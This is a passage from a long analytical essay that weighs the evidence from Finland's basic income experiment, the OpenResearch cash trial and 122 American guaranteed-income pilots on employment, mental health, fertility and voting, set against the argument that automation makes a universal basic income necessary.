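The random draw still made the two groups comparable, but in 2018 researchers were no longer comparing the basic income with the old system. If the basic income alone added four days of work a year, and the reform added three days in the control group and one in the treatment group, the measured effect would be only two days. The reform could also have made the measured effect too large. It might have pushed the control group into programmes rather than jobs, and Verho and colleagues suggest that the public debate about it may have had more influence on basic income recipients, who gained more from working.

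The reform is a particular problem because the researchers' planned main measure was the number of days people worked between 1 November 2017 and 31 October 2018, and ten of those 12 months came after the reform. The 2017 figures are a cleaner test, but they cover only the first year, when people may still have been getting used to the payment.

### A basic income without the taxes

The Finnish payment had all five features of a UBI except universality, but it was too small to be a full basic income. Nearly two-thirds of the people in Verho and colleagues' calculations also received housing benefit, which suggests that few could have lived on 560 euros alone.

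The last premise of the argument from automation is that people will keep doing needed work once they receive the money. Because the trial included only unemployed people, it could not show whether a nurse with a steady job would cut her hours. It also gave participants little extra money that might have tempted them to stay at home. If any of them worked less, the most likely reason would be that they no longer had to look for a job. Removing this requirement could also have offset the effect of better pay, and with only one treatment group, researchers cannot separate the two effects.

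Like most trials, the Finnish experiment was too small to affect wages. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, by Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, adds that the participants differed so much from other Finns their age that the results provide little evidence about anyone else.

The experiment's largest omission was the tax that would pay for a national scheme. Kangas reports that giving adults 550 euros a month without raising taxes would leave an annual deficit of about 11 billion euros, a fifth of the Finnish state budget. The planners calculated that the state would need a flat tax of 43% on all income above the basic income to cover the cost. The table uses their simulations to show how much better off a person would be after taking a job at 2,000 euros a month.

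| | Rules of 2016 | €550 basic income, taxes unchanged | €550 basic income, 43% flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single person | €674 | €978 | €784 |
| Single parent of two | €594 | €708 | €376 |

Once the tax is included, the single person keeps only about a third of the improvement, and the single parent has less reason to work than under the old rules. The tax can also reduce the gain from part-time work. A single person who takes a job at 1,000 euros would be 364 euros better off under the flat tax, compared with 483 under the 2016 rules. These simulations don't account for changes in how much people work, so the necessary tax rate could be higher or lower.

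Salokangas and colleagues nevertheless call the experiment "budget-neutral". That is roughly true of participants who stayed unemployed, since the payment replaced a benefit of similar size, but every participant who worked cost the state extra money. The tax also affects public support for a basic income. In September 2015, 69% of Finns surveyed supported a basic income. That December, only 35% supported a payment of 500 euros when the question mentioned a 40% flat tax.

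Kangas defended the generous design by arguing that such a small trial needed a strong incentive to produce a visible effect, and asked, "If this generous model has no effect, what will?" This is a fair defence if the aim is to learn whether financial incentives matter to this group. A weak response would suggest that a less generous, tax-funded version would not get many more of them into work, but a strong response would not show that such a version would work, because most of its recipients would face higher taxes on their wages. The trial's incentives are closer to those of a UBI paid for by taxes on capital or AI companies, which could leave taxes on wages as they are.

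## What the Finnish experiment found

In its first year, the basic income hardly changed how much people worked. Verho and colleagues counted the days on which each person had an ordinary job, leaving out subsidised jobs and contracts that paid very little. In 2017 the control group averaged 49 such days and recipients had 1.5 more. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.3 to 5.4 days, so the data are compatible with anything from a 5% fall in work to an 11% rise. In 2018 the control group averaged 77 days and recipients had 6.6 more, with an interval of 1.3 to 11.9 days.

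| Yearly average | Control group, 2017 | Recipients' difference | Control group, 2018 | Recipients' difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days employed | 49 | +1.5 | 77 | +6.6 |
| Earnings | €4,251 | +€9 | €6,715 | +€295 |
| Taxable income plus basic income | €11,965 | +€1,362 | €13,469 | +€1,873 |
| Social assistance | €1,344 | −€430 | €1,419 | −€469 |
| Days in job programmes | 110 | −13 | 96 | −16 |

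Chance alone could explain both differences in earnings. Recipients' incomes rose much more than their earnings, mainly because people with jobs kept the basic income on top of their wages. The state got some of this money back, since recipients needed about a third less social assistance.

The government had hoped that people would take more short and part-time jobs, and there is weak evidence that they did. Including even the smallest contracts raises the estimated first-year effect from 1.5 days to 3.3, though the true effect could still be zero. In the control group, 57% of people had no earnings. The share was 1.4 percentage points lower among recipients, a difference that could also be due to chance.

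The second-year result is harder to interpret. During 2017 the share of people with a job rose from 8% to 18% in the control group, and recipients followed almost the same path. In 2018 recipients were fairly consistently about two percentage points ahead. The government also tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits that year, so the 6.6 extra days of work reflect both policies. They may also include a delayed effect of the basic income, because someone who has been out of work for years may need more than a year to find a job.

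In *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated*, Verho and Hämäläinen doubt that the reform matters much to the overall conclusion. They suggest that a difference of two days might only have made the result statistically insignificant. Subtracting two days from the estimate would leave 4.6 days, with an interval of −0.7 to 9.9. Without adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the estimate falls to 5.6 days and the interval just includes zero. The adjustment is reasonable, though, because by chance slightly more recipients than controls were on the means-tested benefit, which goes to people with a weaker work history.

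### Why better incentives moved so little

Someone on the basic income who took a job at €2,000 a month gained 67% more from working than someone on ordinary benefits. Verho and colleagues compare this with Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, a 1990s trial that paid long-term welfare recipients, mostly single mothers, a generous temporary supplement if they worked full time. In that trial, each 1% increase in the gain from working raised employment by about 0.38%. If Finns had responded as strongly, recipients' employment would have risen by about 25% (67 × 0.38). The upper end of the confidence interval for the first-year effect on employment was 11%, so the Finnish response was less than half as strong.

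Recipients seem to have known that wages would not affect their basic income. Kela said so clearly in its letter, and by the end of March 2017 almost 40% of recipients had contacted Kela with questions or for guidance.

More likely, money was not the main obstacle for many of the participants. The employment services had recorded a work-limiting health problem for 16% of the people in the trial, and many had little education. Kari Hämäläinen, one of the researchers, is quoted in Silicon Republic as saying that for some of these people the problems of finding a job "are not related to bureaucracy or to financial incentives". The two trials also rewarded different jobs. The Canadian supplement was largest for low-paid full-time work, while the Finnish incentive was strongest at wages that many participants may have been unable to earn.

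Recipients whose incentives to work improved least had better employment results than those whose incentives improved most, which suggests that weak incentives were not the main obstacle. In 2018 the third with the smallest improvement were employed for 14.6 more days than comparable controls, and the third with the largest improvement for 3.2 fewer. Couples with children, who worked 13.9 extra days, account for much of this pattern. Parents could also claim a supplement that required them to keep looking for work, so better pay and continued pressure may have worked together. But the groups are small and Verho and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, so these results are at most a hint.

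Ending compulsory job search could also have cancelled out the effect of better pay, but Verho and colleagues think this unlikely because so few recipients took advantage of the change.

### Why recipients kept going to the employment office

Recipients could ignore the employment office without losing any of the €560. Yet in 2017 about two-thirds of them agreed an employment plan with a caseworker, only five percentage points fewer than in the control group. Recipients spent 11% fewer days in job programmes than the control group. A year into the trial, nearly half of recipients still claimed unemployment benefits, although for most of the trial this share was 15 to 17 percentage points lower than in the control group.

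The reason is fairly clear for parents, who had to follow the usual rules to keep their child supplements. But many people without children also kept claiming, and Verho and colleagues think the extra payments for joining a programme attracted them. The average programme participant spent 145 working days in programmes in 2017 and received expense money for 73 of them and a supplement for 34, which together raised their benefits by 13.7%. This was a real gain for someone who lived close to the programme and spent little on travel. Verho and colleagues suspect that such payments encourage unemployed people to wait for the next programme instead of looking for a job.

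Kela's own advice may also have influenced recipients. Its *Basic income experiment* (2020) says that anyone receiving a basic income "should remain registered" as a jobseeker and apply for unemployment benefits. Claiming online was easy, and recipients knew they might need the ordinary benefit again in January 2019. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence that unemployed people like job programmes, or that they would keep attending them without extra pay. For the same reason, the small employment effect doesn't settle what would happen if a state abolished the conditions altogether.

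### A larger effect on year-end employment

Salokangas and colleagues report a more impressive effect for 2017 and 2018 together. Recipients were 2.8 percentage points more likely to be employed at the end of the year, compared with a baseline of 12.8%, with an interval of roughly 1 to 4.6 points.

A gap of 2.8 points that lasted all year would amount to about ten extra days of employment per person. The average of Verho and colleagues' two yearly estimates is only about four days, or 1.1 points. Verho and colleagues counted days of employment over the whole year, including early 2017, when hardly anyone had had time to respond. They also excluded subsidised and very low-paid jobs. Salokangas and colleagues counted who had a job at the end of the year, so a contract that started in December counts as much as one that lasted all year. Because they combined the two years, their figure includes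 the effect of the 2018 reform, and readers cannot tell from it how much of the gap had opened before then.

The true effect could easily be around one or two points, which would fit both studies. Salokangas and colleagues conclude that a basic income in a developed welfare state "does not significantly enhance employment", but the rise in their own results is statistically significant, so their conclusion makes sense only if it means that the effect is small.

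### Better mental health, according to the survey

Interviewers phoned participants between October and December 2018, in the last weeks of the trial, and asked five questions about anxiety, low mood and happiness over the past four weeks. In Hiilamo and Oberndorfer's (2025) analysis of the answers, *Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health*, 16% of recipients scored low enough to be at risk of a mood or anxiety disorder, compared with 24% of the control group. Adjusted for background, the difference was 8 percentage points, with an interval of 3 to 12.

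The Nomad Today reported in its account of the first results that 17% of recipients felt highly stressed, compared with 25% of the control group, and that 55% of recipients rated their health as good or very good, compared with 46%. According to Kela, recipients were also more satisfied with their lives, felt less lonely, and rated their memory and concentration more highly.

However, only 31% of the recipients and 20% of the control group members whom interviewers tried to reach took part in the survey. If the people who answered differed from those who didn't, the survey could show an improvement that never happened. Suppose each group had 1,000 people, 240 of them in poor mental health, and the basic income had no effect.

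| | Recipients who answer | Controls who answer |
|---|---|---|
| Of 240 people in poor mental health | 50 (21%) | 48 (20%) |
| Of 760 people in better mental health | 263 (35%) | 154 (20%) |
| Poor mental health among those who answer | 16% | 24% |

This reproduces both the response rates and the survey result, but only if the payment made healthier people much more willing to take the call and had almost no influence on the others. That is an extreme assumption, but a weaker version could explain part of the difference. Survey weights correct for age, sex, language and similar traits, but they can't correct for mental health, which nobody had measured before the trial.

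### What the health registers add

Finnish registers cover everybody, so they avoid this problem. Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho (2025), in *Health effects of cash transfers*, examined all prescription medicines and found that the experiment reduced the use of psychiatric drugs by 8–11%. Outpatient visits to specialists for mental health also seemed to fall. The study found no effect on other health outcomes.

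Salokangas and colleagues think it unlikely that prescriptions fell because people stopped getting treatment they needed, since Finland subsidises these drugs generously and recipients did not cut back on other medicines. A drop in sickness benefit claims is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kela subtracted the basic income from sickness benefit, so recipients had little to gain from claiming it, and the average sickness benefit they received fell by almost half. People who do not need the benefit have less reason to see a doctor, which alone could have reduced visits and prescriptions somewhat, even if nobody felt better.

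Mental health probably did improve, since the survey and the registers both point to an improvement and have different weaknesses. The registers suggest that it was modest. The survey's figures, 24% and 16%, would mean a third fewer people in poor mental health, a much larger change than an 8–11% fall in medication use. Both results can be right, since many people with low mood take no medicine, but the survey probably overstates the improvement.

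### Higher income or fewer conditions

Hämäläinen and colleagues argue that people felt better mainly because the extra money let them pay their bills. The experiment raised average income by 9–11%, partly because payments overlapped at the start. Most participants kept claiming benefits, so they still had to meet the usual obligations.

Hiilamo and Oberndorfer suggest instead that recipients may have felt more in control because they had less paperwork and no duty to apply for jobs. This could be true even of recipients who kept claiming benefits. A parent on the basic income who missed an appointment risked losing the child supplement, while a parent in the control group could lose most of their income, so the first parent might have worried much less about the same meetings.

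The 2018 reform is a third possible explanation. It threatened the control group with benefit cuts, so some of the difference may have come from controls feeling worse. The improvement faded after the trial, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the extra income and the freedom from conditions ended on the same day. To separate those two effects, researchers would have needed another group that received the same extra money under the old rules. Income is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. The answer matters to supporters of a UBI because, if the money accounted for most of the improvement, a more generous conditional benefit might achieve as much.

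### After the payments stopped

Salokangas and colleagues compared the two groups before, during and after the experiment. The last three columns show how recipients differed from the control group. All differences except those for income are in percentage points.

| Yearly outcome | Baseline | 2015–2016 | 2017–2018 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable income | €13,167 | −€85 | +€1,549 | −€348 |
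| Employed at year-end | 12.8% | −0.8 | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| Received social assistance | 36.4% | −0.8 | −5.6 | −0.1 |
| Bought psychiatric drugs | 20.0% | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Psychiatric contact in primary care | 6.6% | −0.4 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Moved home | 22.5% | −0.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Conceived a child | 2.4% | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The effects on employment, social assistance and psychiatric care had practically disappeared by 2019–2020. If the basic income had helped people into lasting careers, the gap in employment should have continued after the payments ended. Recipients' incomes were slightly lower than the control group's, for unclear reasons.

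The drug figures are more ambiguous. The difference after the trial was nearly as large as during it, but no longer statistically significant. Recipients had also been slightly less likely to buy these drugs before the trial, so the basic income may not explain the whole gap. The payments also had no clear effect on whether people moved home. Female recipients moved more often than controls after the trial, by 1.9 points, but with so many outcomes and subgroups, a few such differences will appear by chance.

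### Did men or women gain more?

The studies differ on whether the effect on employment was different for men and women. Salokangas and colleagues find that employment rose by 3.6 points among men, with no significant change among women. Verho and colleagues find nearly equal gains in 2018, 6.5 days of employment for men and 6.8 for women.

The contradiction is sharper for psychiatric drugs. Salokangas and colleagues find a decline only among men, whose likelihood of buying any such drug fell by 2.5 percentage points. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer write that Hämäläinen and colleagues found a stronger effect among women. Both could be true, because Salokangas and colleagues measured whether people bought the drugs at all, while Hämäläinen and colleagues measured doses. If some men stopped buying the drugs while more women reduced their dose, the first measure would show an effect among men and the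 second a larger one among women. In the survey, men and women benefited about equally.

Later papers also disagree about whether Hämäläinen and colleagues found a larger decline among people who had used these drugs before or among those who had not. Salokangas and colleagues say it was strongest among people with no earlier use, which would suggest that the basic income prevented illness. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer report a larger decline among previous users. The original paper's abstract gives only the overall reduction. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer's account is more plausible, at least for the total amount of medicine, because existing users presumably take most of it and a fall of 8–11% would be hard to reach without them. The claim about prevention is therefore weakly supported for now.

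Splitting the 2,000 recipients into men and women leaves about 1,000 in each group, which makes the estimates very imprecise. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer had the same problem when they looked for differences between groups in the survey. The share of people in poor mental health was 20 percentage points lower among recipients aged 30 to 34 than among controls of that age, but only 3 points lower among those aged 55 and over. Even this large gap between age groups could be due to chance.

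### The dispute over births

Salokangas and colleagues find no effect on fertility, but Simanainen (2025), in *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women*, finds two opposite effects. The 462 female recipients aged 25 to 39 were less likely to give birth than comparable women in the control group. By the sixteenth month, the share who had had a child conceived after the trial began was 1.8 percentage points lower than the control group's 4.0%. The 126 women whose husbands or partners received the basic income were more likely to give birth. By the end of the trial, their share was 6.6 percentage points higher than the control group's 14.1%.

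The payment rules plausibly explain the difference. A woman on the basic income could keep €560 a month on top of a wage, but only until December 2018. If she had a baby, Kela subtracted the payment from her parental benefit, so she had a financial reason to postpone pregnancy. A woman whose partner received the basic income could have a child without the couple losing the money.

Salokangas and colleagues may have missed this because they combined men and women of all ages in the trial, so fewer births to female recipients and more children fathered by male recipients would cancel out. They describe Simanainen's sample as people under 44, but the original paper covers women under 40, the group in which most births occur.

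Simanainen's results are still fragile, because each depends on about eight women. Some details also don't fit the explanation well. Women who gave birth by the sixteenth month had conceived in the first half of 2017, when recipients were not yet working more than the control group. If women had only postponed having children, the gap should have closed after the payments ended. It did not, although by the fortieth month it was no longer statistically significant. Among the partners, 55% of those in the basic income group had a foreign first language, compared with 43% in the control group. Women with a foreign first language had more children in the main sample, so this imbalance probably exaggerates the increase. The experiment may have affected when people had children, but it was too small to establish that.

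### More people voted

The basic income seems to have had a lasting effect on voter turnout. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) linked the experiment to voting records and found that the basic income raised turnout in municipal elections by about 3 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people on the edge of not voting, whose turnout rose by 6–8 points, and it persisted in national elections after the payments ended.

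This result bears on Joanna Bryson's warning that people who live on a transfer become expendable. If people could no longer protect their incomes by striking, an unconditional payment that made them more likely to vote would help. But the Finnish recipients belonged to a small minority in a working democracy, so the result can't show how a government would treat voters whose labour it no longer needed.

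### A failure and a success

The preliminary results, released in February 2019, were mixed. *Preliminary results of the basic income experiment*, from VATT, the economic research institute where Verho and Hämäläinen work, reported in its title that wellbeing had improved and that there were no effects on employment in the first year. A 2021 VATT paper had a blunter title, *The Finnish Basic Income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment effects*.

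That is a fair verdict on the government's main aim. The trial offered larger financial incentives than a tax-funded national scheme could, and it got few extra people into work. But recipients worked about as much as before, or more, even though the state had removed the duty to look for a job. The small employment effect therefore doesn't support critics who expected people with a basic income to stop working, although the first-year interval allows for a fall of up to 5%.

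Supporters of basic income emphasise mental health. Scott Santens, in *Finland gave two groups identical payments*, calls the basic income "a universally beneficial policy for mental health". The title is wrong, since average income rose by 9–11%, which is the researchers' main explanation for the improvement. A trial of unemployed people also cannot establish a universal benefit. The survey found no group that was harmed, but it cannot rule one out, since its results for people aged 55 and over are compatible with anything from a 12-point improvement to a 6-point deterioration. The evidence does support a more careful claim, that an unconditional payment probably made unemployed people's lives somewhat better without reducing how much they worked.

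The experiment gives modest support to one premise of the automation argument for basic income, that people will keep doing needed work. The support is only modest because the participants had little work to give up. The results also suggest that cash may not help displaced workers find new jobs, since letting people keep more of their wages will achieve little if they lack the skills or health that employers want.

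### What Finland did next

The payments ended on schedule on 31 December 2018. Recipients who were still unemployed had to register as jobseekers and claim the ordinary benefit again. When Kela last edited its page on the experiment in March 2023, it said there were no plans for new trials.

The social policy researcher Heikki Hiilamo (2022) writes in *A Truly Missed Opportunity* that the experiment affected Finnish debates on social policy and featured in political debates around the world. The employment results gave a government little reason to extend the scheme, though the experiment had not tested the broader reform its designers had in mind. Verho and colleagues suggest that help aimed directly at the problems of the long-term unemployed might do more to get them into work. That would be a sensible response to Finland's unemployment in 2017, when jobs existed but some people could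 not get them.

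## The OpenResearch study and other American pilots

The OpenResearch trial, which grew out of Sam Altman's 2016 offer, is a better test than Finland's of whether people keep working when they get extra money. More than half of its 3,000 participants had jobs at the start, and the payment raised recipients' household income by about 40%. Recipients worked somewhat less than the control group, did not find better jobs, and felt better only in the first year.

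### How the trial worked

According to *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* (Baggott, 2024), OpenAI, through OpenResearch, supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments. Public grants, including some from the US National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, helped pay for the research. Two other nonprofits, one in Texas and one in Illinois, made the payments.

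Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in or near Dallas or Chicago, including in smaller towns and rural counties. Their household income in 2019 averaged $29,900 and could not exceed three times the federal poverty line. The nonprofits left out people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because the payments might have made them ineligible for that help. Illinois passed a law to let recipients keep their food assistance and other benefits, while Texas protected fewer programmes.

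Most participants joined after a letter offered them "$50 or more" a month. At first everyone got $50, some for as long as a year. Researchers then drew 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and the other 2,000 stayed on $50. The small payment gave the control group a reason to stay in touch, and 96% of participants answered the interview held after about 30 months.

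The $1,000 was tax-free and did not shrink when people earned more, so any change in how much they worked was a pure income effect. OpenResearch tested whether extra money leads people to work less, while Finland's trial tested whether more people take jobs when work pays better. Neither trial included the taxes that would fund a national scheme.

### A moderate fall in work

In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues find that the payment lowered employment by 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 7.4 points. The employment rate in the control group was 63%. Recipients also worked one to two fewer hours a week, and their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower.

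Employment rose during the trial from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Enrolment took place largely during the pandemic, when many people had lost their jobs, and the payment slightly slowed recipients' return to work.

Most of the difference came from people who had no main job, and little came from people who gave up a second one. A typical spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the control group, and the payment lengthened it by 0.8 months.

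Recipients' partners also worked less, and together the two worked about 2.5 fewer hours a week, roughly twice the fall for recipients alone. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that household income apart from the payment fell by 28 cents for each dollar received, but this figure depends on an adjustment. When interviewers asked for a single total, recipients reported $4,300 a year less household income than controls, or 38 cents per dollar. Asked about their individual income in the same way, recipients reported $2,400 less than controls, a gap a third larger than the $1,800 that researchers got by adding up separate sources. The researchers scaled the household figure down in the same proportion, to $3,200, which is 28% of the extra $11,400 a year that recipients got. The adjustment is sensible, but nobody checked it against the partners' own pay records.

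For each 10% of extra income, participants worked about 1.6% fewer hours, compared with the 0.5% to 1% that Hoynes and Rothstein estimated. If everyone responded like these participants, a UBI of $12,000 per adult would reduce hours worked by 4% to 5%, not counting any effect of the taxes.

That is only a rough guide, because the response varied among participants. Those with higher starting incomes reduced their work more, which suggests that a national scheme might reduce work by more than the trial did. In OpenResearch's 2024 figures, recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job than controls of the same age, while those over 30 were just as likely to have one. These comparisons are exploratory, and most would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of subgroups tested.

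The fall was also larger in Texas than in Illinois. Vivalt and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including Texas's lower cost of living, meagre public benefits and faster job growth. If people leave a job more readily when they expect to find another, workers who fear that AI will take the remaining jobs might keep theirs. The trial cannot confirm this because the two states differ in too many ways.

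### Why the estimate doubled

In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, Vivalt and colleagues reported smaller effects, with employment falling by 2.0 percentage points and income by $1,500 a year. A later revision raised these figures to 3.9 points and about $2,000, and the latest version gives 4.1 points and $1,800.

The main reason is that researchers later obtained the wage records that employers file every quarter with state unemployment insurance agencies. These records show a larger effect than the 2024 estimates, which relied on what participants told interviewers.

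| Source | Control group employed | Recipients' difference |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 74% | −2.3 points |
| Employers' records | 61% | −6.6 points |
| Both combined | 63% | −4.1 points |

The survey estimate has barely changed since 2024. The combined estimate uses the records that researchers could find, and survey answers for people who refused access to theirs.

Neither source is clearly right. Employers' records miss many freelancers and gig workers, so they would exaggerate the effect if recipients had switched to that kind of work, but the surveys show no sign that they did. Recipients may instead have overstated in the surveys how much they worked. During the trial they came to see work as more important and to think worse of people without jobs, which could have made them reluctant to admit being out of work.

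The combined figure is also incomplete, because it leaves out roughly 700 people who agreed to share their records but whom researchers could not match to those records. Match rates were similar in the two groups, so the omission probably did not create the effect, but it is a reason to treat 4.1 points as the middle of a range that includes the survey result.

In January 2026 the employment study was still a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The companion study on health was further along, with a status of "revise and resubmit" at the *American Economic Review*, according to *New Research*, a list of papers by Sarah Miller, an economist who worked on both studies.

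### Where the time and money went

Participants recorded whole days in a phone app, in 15-minute blocks. Recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure and some on travel other than commuting. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small average increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for a job or self-improvement.

Recipients did very different things. OpenResearch describes a father, Nathan, who halved his 50-hour week to be with his four-year-old son. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, took a break and mostly played a video game. Lisa took a lower-paid job with better prospects and was earning close to $100,000 two years later, but too few recipients made gains like hers to raise average wages.

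The money is harder to trace. The table shows what happened to each extra dollar, both as participants reported it and after correcting for spending that surveys usually miss.

| | As reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spending | 30 cents | 49 cents |
| Household income given up | 28 cents | 28 cents |
| Change in savings minus debts | −2 cents | −2 cents |
| Unexplained | 44 cents | 25 cents |

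People probably spent most of the unexplained part as well, since their savings barely grew. Spending rose most on everyday goods and services, such as food and transport. Eva Vivalt told Baggott that perhaps 1% of the money went on gambling, smoking or alcohol.

This pattern weakens a common objection to temporary trials. In the standard economic model, people who know that a payment will last three years save about 90% of it. They would spend only about $95 a month more than the control group, counting any earnings they give up as spending, so a trial would be a poor guide to the effects of a permanent income. These recipients treated the money as income to live on, so their behaviour may tell us more about a permanent payment than the model implies. But the effect on work shrank towards the end, perhaps because people were preparing to live without the money.

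### Longer searches without better jobs

Vivalt and colleagues find no improvement in job quality across 35 measures, including pay, benefits, stability and treatment by managers. Supporters of cash payments often hope that recipients will find better jobs because they can afford to wait. Recipients were more likely than controls to look for work and to apply for it, and they searched for longer, but they applied for about 0.8 fewer jobs in three months than the control group, which averaged 5.5. Recipients with jobs earned 13 cents an hour less than controls, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Economists and other forecasters had expected a gain of about 90 cents.

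Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who started one did not clearly rise. They did not earn more degrees overall, though those in their twenties may have studied a little more. Any benefit from the extra study would come after the trial.

As in Finland, the results give little reason to expect that cash will help people who lose their jobs to AI find good new ones.

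### A better first year

In the first year, recipients were less stressed, better fed and more satisfied with their lives. By the second year the gains in wellbeing had mostly disappeared, so a study that stopped after 12 months, as many American pilots did, would have reported a success. Recipients' physical health did not improve, although they used hospitals more and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. Parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely, but most school results stayed the same.

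The result also bears on the dispute about why Finns on the basic income reported better mental health. The Finnish researchers mainly credited the extra income, but in the American trial income rose about four times as much and the improvement in mental health did not last. That makes extra money a less convincing explanation and somewhat strengthens the case for relief from benefit rules, which the American payment did not provide. The comparison is imperfect, because the Americans were a different group and were living through a pandemic.

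The Finnish payments seem to have raised voter turnout, while the OpenResearch payments had no effect on political participation. One possible reason is that the Finns got their money from the state and the Americans from a charity. If so, privately funded trials are weak evidence of how a public UBI would affect voters.

### Waste or value for money

People who expected the payments to launch careers or improve health can reasonably call the results poor. In the third year, recipients' households had an income of about $57,700, including the payments, compared with about $51,600 for control households. Recipients received $11,400 more in payments than controls, but their households were only about $6,100 better off because recipients and their partners earned less.

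Vivalt and colleagues describe the same response as moderate and estimate that the payments were worth roughly as much to recipients as they would cost the public. Recipients who earn less pay less tax, which adds about 4 cents to the cost of each dollar paid out. The government would therefore spend $1.04 to give someone a dollar, a ratio of value to cost of about 0.96.

This calculation counts free time as a benefit. If a recipient gives up $50 of pay for an afternoon off, the afternoon must be worth at least that much to her. Critics who think public money should produce something besides free time will not accept this, and more data would not settle the disagreement, though their objection would be much weaker if machines did most of the work. The ratio also leaves out any harm done by raising the tax, which voters would have to weigh too. And it depends on recipients having low tax rates.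 If people who lose 30% of each extra dollar in tax also earned 28 cents less per dollar received, the government would lose about 8 cents in tax revenue instead of 4.

The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, gives a more flattering account in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026). It says that when recipients in American pilots cut their hours, they nearly always gave the time to their families, often by dropping a second or third job. It cites single parents in the OpenResearch trial, who were 18% less likely to work two jobs. That may be true of single parents, but across the whole trial most of the fall in hours came from main jobs, and average time on childcare did not change.

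### What 122 pilots add up to

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, by Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew, covers 122 American pilots, including the OpenResearch trial. Together the pilots allocated $481 million to recipients. Only 52 had published results for individuals, and 30 of these were randomised trials that reported employment outcomes.

On average, the 30 trials raised employment by 0.8 percentage points. But in the four with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

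| Pilot | Recipients | Payment | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 a month for a year | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | About $400 a month for nine months | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | $1,000 a month for three years | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | About $450 a month for two years | −5 points |

The simple average gives a trial with 100 recipients the same weight as the Los Angeles trial, which had 3,202. Weighting each trial by its number of recipients changes the average from +0.8 to about −0.4 points. The 26 smaller trials average +1.4 points, about 4.6 points higher than the large trials.

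Chance could easily explain part of this gap. The median trial has about 150 recipients and 175 controls. If half of each group had jobs, the confidence interval would extend about 11 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to distinguish a large gain from a large loss. The published results vary about as much as this suggests, from −18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to +20 in Denver. The results of two pilots for people who had been in prison were +6 points in Gainesville and −3 in Durham.

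Averaging 26 trials removes much of the scatter but leaves an uncertainty of about 3.4 points either way. The true average for the small trials could therefore be as low as −2, which is not far from the results of the large ones.

Attrition can be worse, because it can push many results in the same direction. In the 26 trials for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate attrition, an average of 37% of participants were missing at the end. Suppose a trial has 200 people in each group, half of each group have jobs, and the payment has no effect. With 37% attrition in both groups, 126 people in each answer the final survey.

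| | Recipients who answer | Controls who answer |
|---|---|---|
| Of 100 people with a job | 66 | 60 |
| Of 100 people without a job | 60 | 66 |
| Employment among those who answer | 52.4% | 47.6% |

The payment appears to raise employment by 4.8 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the small and large trials. Small differences in who responds are enough to produce this result. Recipients who are doing well are slightly more willing to talk about the money, while controls with jobs are slightly more likely to be too busy to respond. If these differences ran the other way, the payment would appear to reduce employment. Nobody knows which happened in the real trials.

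The Los Angeles pilot relied on surveys and lost 55% of its participants, so its result is less reliable than its large sample suggests. Chelsea's payments were small and brief, which may be why they had no clear effect. The OpenResearch estimate deserves the most weight because the study had a fairly large sample, lost very few participants and used records that do not depend on survey answers. The estimate is also in the same direction as most earlier research on how people respond to extra income.

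The difference between the small pilots' results and the large ones' may still be real, because many of the small pilots served particular groups, such as young mothers. Corinth and Mayhew found no strong patterns by payment size, timing or most participant characteristics. All 30 trials ran at least partly during the pandemic or soon after it, when other government payments and a fast-changing job market could have affected the results.

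Economic Security Project, which reviewed more than 40 pilots, including many of the same ones, concludes that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". But some of its evidence compares recipients only with their own past. In Saint Paul, Minnesota, for example, employment rose 14 points, from 49% before the payments to 63% six months after they ended. Employment among OpenResearch's recipients also rose 14 points during the trial, but it rose 15 points in the control group. Without that control group, a small negative effect would have looked like a large gain.

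### Stockton and the Bay Area

Stockton, California, ran one of the first and best-known pilots, with money from the Economic Security Project. From February 2019 it gave 131 people $500 a month for two years. Corinth and Mayhew estimate that the payments raised employment by 7 percentage points relative to a control group of 200. With groups of that size, the confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +18 points even if nobody drops out. The pilot is weak evidence that cash helps people into work, though it makes a very large fall in employment unlikely.

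Recent pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, with funding from Google, paid about $1,300 a month for a year. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), Eli Tan, a *New York Times* reporter, describes some of the recipients he followed. One, a mother in Santa Cruz who attended community college, used the money to support her toddler and took in her mother and sister when her grandfather died. Other parents took their children to an amusement park for the first time. Tan says such things "really don't show up anywhere in economic data", and employment figures do miss them. But his account has no control group, so it cannot show how these families would have managed without the payments.

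## Other trials and permanent schemes, and what none has tested

The recent American pilots mostly paid a fixed sum to a small group of people for a limited time. Other trials and a few permanent schemes use designs that those pilots did not, such as payments that shrink as people earn more, payments to whole towns, and payments with no end date.

### Payments that shrink as people earn more

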